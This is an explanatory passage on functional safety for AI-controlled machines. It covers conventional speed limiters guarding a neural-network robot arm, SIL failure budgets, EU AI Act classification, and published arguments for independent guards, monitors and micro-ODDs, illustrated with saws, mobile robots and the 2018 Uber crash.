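The first term is how far the person walks before the arm stops, and the other two are how far the arm moves. The table uses illustrative values of 1.6 metres per second for walking speed, 0.1 seconds for reaction time and 5 metres per second squared for braking.

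| Speed of the arm | Time until it stops | Person walks | Arm moves | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 0.5 s | 0.80 m | 0.60 m | 1.40 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.3 s | 0.48 m | 0.20 m | 0.68 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.2 s | 0.32 m | 0.08 m | 0.40 m |

If the network orders 2 metres per second when someone is 0.9 metres away, the limiter allows only about 1.3.

Suppose the hazard analysis requires SIL 2, which means less than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. If the scanner fails dangerously 3 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, the limiter's hardware 10⁻⁷ times and the brakes 4 × 10⁻⁷ times, the total is 8 × 10⁻⁷, which is within the limit. The network isn't part of the sum because, however often it orders a dangerous speed, the arm will move too fast to stop in time only if the guard fails. The programmers can also develop the limiter using SIL 2 methods, because the formula gives them a complete specification.

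The guard might also reduce the legal requirements for the network. Under the AI Act's definition, as amended by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, a safety component is one meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), AI that makes a gas appliance burn more efficiently is a safety component if the appliance is designed so that an AI failure could cause an explosion or a build-up of carbon monoxide. By the same logic, a network that only plans efficient packing might not be a safety component if the limiter catches all its dangerous errors. The draft lists a camera network that stops or slows the robot to protect people as an example of a safety component.

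Safety depends on the limiter catching every dangerous error. The formula covers collisions with the moving arm, but not a bottle thrown across the room because the network opened the gripper too early. The scanner can't measure the distance to someone hidden behind a pallet. The engineers therefore have to identify every way the network could hurt someone and show that the limiter or another safeguard prevents it.

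The guard also reduces production time because the limiter stops the arm for trolleys as well as people. If passing trolleys stop the arm 40 times an hour for six seconds each, the factory loses four minutes of production every hour.

### Why the guard can earn trust and the network can't

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the general argument for such guards. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule, n hours of testing without failure give, on their own, only an even chance of another n hours without failure. If engineers have studied the design closely enough to be 95 per cent confident that it has no faults, the same test supports roughly another 10n hours. A test of 10,000 hours could then justify the first 100,000 hours of use, and experience from that period could justify the next period.

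The limiter's engineers can gain this confidence by checking a short program against the formula, but nobody can check a network's weights that way. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want safety to depend as little as possible on the network.

The argument is strongest when the guard's own sensors and software are conventional. For example, if a drone must stay inside a block of airspace, an ordinary navigation system can detect when it reaches the edge, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back. A "virtual cage" of this kind might work for many robots. Designers can also change the task to make a simple guard possible. For example, a driverless shuttle bus on its own closed track doesn't need AI to recognise other road users.

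Winther and Fredriksen (2025), of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, go further in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*. They argue that it is often unnecessary to assure the AI itself, because people mostly want AI to make a machine work better, not safer. With a separate safety function in place, the AI's mistakes cause stoppages instead of injuries, so they become a reliability problem. They describe two ways to add AI to an existing machine.

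| Existing machine | What the engineers add | What happens if the AI goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It has an independent safety function | The AI, and a monitor that can return control to the old controller | The machine may stop more often, but the safety function still protects people |
| The controller itself keeps the machine safe | The same parts, but people's safety now depends on the monitor | Someone could get hurt if the monitor reacts too late |

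A machine with no independent safety function needs a more demanding argument. The engineers have to show that the monitor reacts before the machine becomes unsafe, that the old controller can recover from that point, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can block the recovery. This may be feasible for a tank that takes minutes to overheat, but much harder for a robot arm that can reach someone in half a second. In either arrangement, Winther and Fredriksen would let the AI keep learning in use, because the safety argument doesn't depend on how the AI behaves.

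Their claim that safety stays the same when there is an independent safety function depends on how often the AI triggers that function. If the AI does so more often than the old controller did, the safety function may need a higher level, as with the reactor vessel. Winther and Fredriksen expect the monitor to prevent most of these extra demands, but engineers should measure whether it does.

"Often" is also easier to accept for factories than for roads. Winther and Fredriksen suggest that a car could stay in its lane by following a cable under the road, and use radar or lidar with simple rules to avoid collisions. A factory can lay a cable in its floor, but few countries could do this for every road. The simple rules wouldn't cover every crash either. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that forward collisions are only one hazard, and cite a study that sorted US crashes into 37 categories.

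### When the guard has to recognise people

The approach doesn't work for a circular saw. The blade has to touch wood but not fingers, so measuring the distance to the nearest object doesn't help. A camera-based guard would have to distinguish a hand from a piece of wood, which would make the learned component part of the safety function again. Wolny and colleagues note that AI already monitors the danger zone of some saws, but only as an assistance function.

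A mobile robot in a yard with cyclists has a similar problem if stopping isn't always enough. To swerve safely, it has to recognise a cyclist and predict where they intend to go. A guard that checks the planned swerve against the robot's own picture of its surroundings will repeat any mistake in that picture. If the network has missed the cyclist, both the planner and the guard will treat the path as clear.

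Detecting an object isn't always enough either. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle. As Bloomfield and Rushby recount, the car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", so it never worked out her path. A guard that relied on the predicted path would have failed too. One that braked for any object ahead might have helped, but it would also have braked for many harmless ones.

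Bloomfield and Rushby recommend adding another layer to reduce such unnecessary interventions. Nuclear power stations have a control system for normal running, a limitation system that corrects deviations early, and a shutdown system as the last resort. Similarly, a second network could recognise people and trolleys near the robot arm and steer the arm around them early enough that the limiter would rarely have to stop it abruptly. This network would need only weak assurance, because the limiter would still prevent collisions if the network failed.

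This works for the robot arm because a conventional guard backs up the AI. A saw guarded only by a camera has no such backup. If its designers added a second network, both networks might miss the same hand, just as the freight train's six detectors might fail together. The designers would do better to look for a simpler signal, such as the difference in electrical conductivity between skin and dry wood.

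Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest dividing the operating conditions into narrow "micro-ODDs", each with its own simple guard. In a marked aisle, the guard could stop the mobile robot for anything in front of it. In the yard, a different guard could limit the robot to walking pace and keep it further from everything that moves. A conventional detector, perhaps one that reads markers in the floor, would switch between the guards. Engineers would have to assure this detector as carefully as the guards, because a robot that applied the aisle's rules in the yard could be going too fast to stop. The method also requires a simple guard for every set of conditions, and a robot limited to walking pace in a yard full of cyclists may be too slow to be useful.

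Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many systems will need some trust in learned perception, and they see a continuum between relying on the guard and relying on the AI. If a saw's only guard is a camera network, its manufacturer is at the AI end of that continuum and has to show how often the network misses a hand. This is the quantitative claim in Adler and Kläs's assurance case.
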